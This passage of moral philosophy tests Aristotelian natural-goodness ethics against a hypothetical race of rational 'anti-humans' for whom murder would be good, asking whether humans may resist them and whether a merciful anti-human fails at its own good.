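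She admits that the step about human beings rests on intuition, though a very strong one. She also thinks we should be humble about the morality of aliens, because everything we know about morality comes from human life. That is enough for her purpose, since she only wants to show that her critics cannot assume an alien morality of cruelty is impossible. But the relativist should be humble too, because human experience gives us no better grounds for being sure that such a morality is possible.

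### Resisting creatures that do no wrong

Even if the relativist is right and murder would be good for anti-humans, we would not have to let them commit it. Pruss remarks that the flourishing of the wolf is the languishing of the sheep, and a shepherd can drive off a wolf without thinking it wicked. On the Aristotelian account, our reasons come from our own good, which includes the safety of our families and neighbours. If anti-humans raided a human village, courage and justice would require its people to fight. A human being who joined the raiders would be acting as badly as any other murderer, because human nature would not have changed.

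Our reasons to intervene would be weaker if anti-humans killed only one another. Gel says that the flourishing of guinea pigs is not a necessary part of human flourishing, but that looking after them might still be good for us, for instance because it exercises care and patience. An Aristotelian could justify rescuing an anti-human from its neighbour in the same way, but this seems to be the wrong reason. The obvious reason is that the victim is about to die, which is bad for it whether or not the killing is good for the killer.

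The relativist has to give up part of our usual condemnation of murder when the killer is a being for whom murder is good. Such a killer would no more deserve punishment than a tiger does. We could call the killing horrible and lock the killer up to protect others, but we could not truthfully tell it that it had acted badly for a creature of its kind or that it had a reason to stop.

The merciful anti-human is harder to accept than the murderous one. Gel asks whether a rational lion would be violating his own true good if compassion moved him to spare an enemy's young. Anyone who accepts that murder could be good for some rational beings has to say yes. An anti-human that took pity on an old neighbour would be failing at its own life, and its friends would be right to worry about it. We might be glad of its pity, and even encourage it for the neighbour's sake, but we would be encouraging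 the anti-human to harm itself.

A relativist could avoid this by saying that murder is good for anti-humans but still wrong, so that the merciful anti-human acts rightly but is worse off. We could then condemn the killers in the ordinary way. Scotus's followers can say this because they separate what is right from what fulfils a creature's nature, but an Aristotelian cannot. Gel insists that acting morally is never against a human being's own true good, and he regards this as the central insight of Aristotelian ethics. If the same holds for every rational animal, then whatever is good for an anti-human can't be wrong for it.
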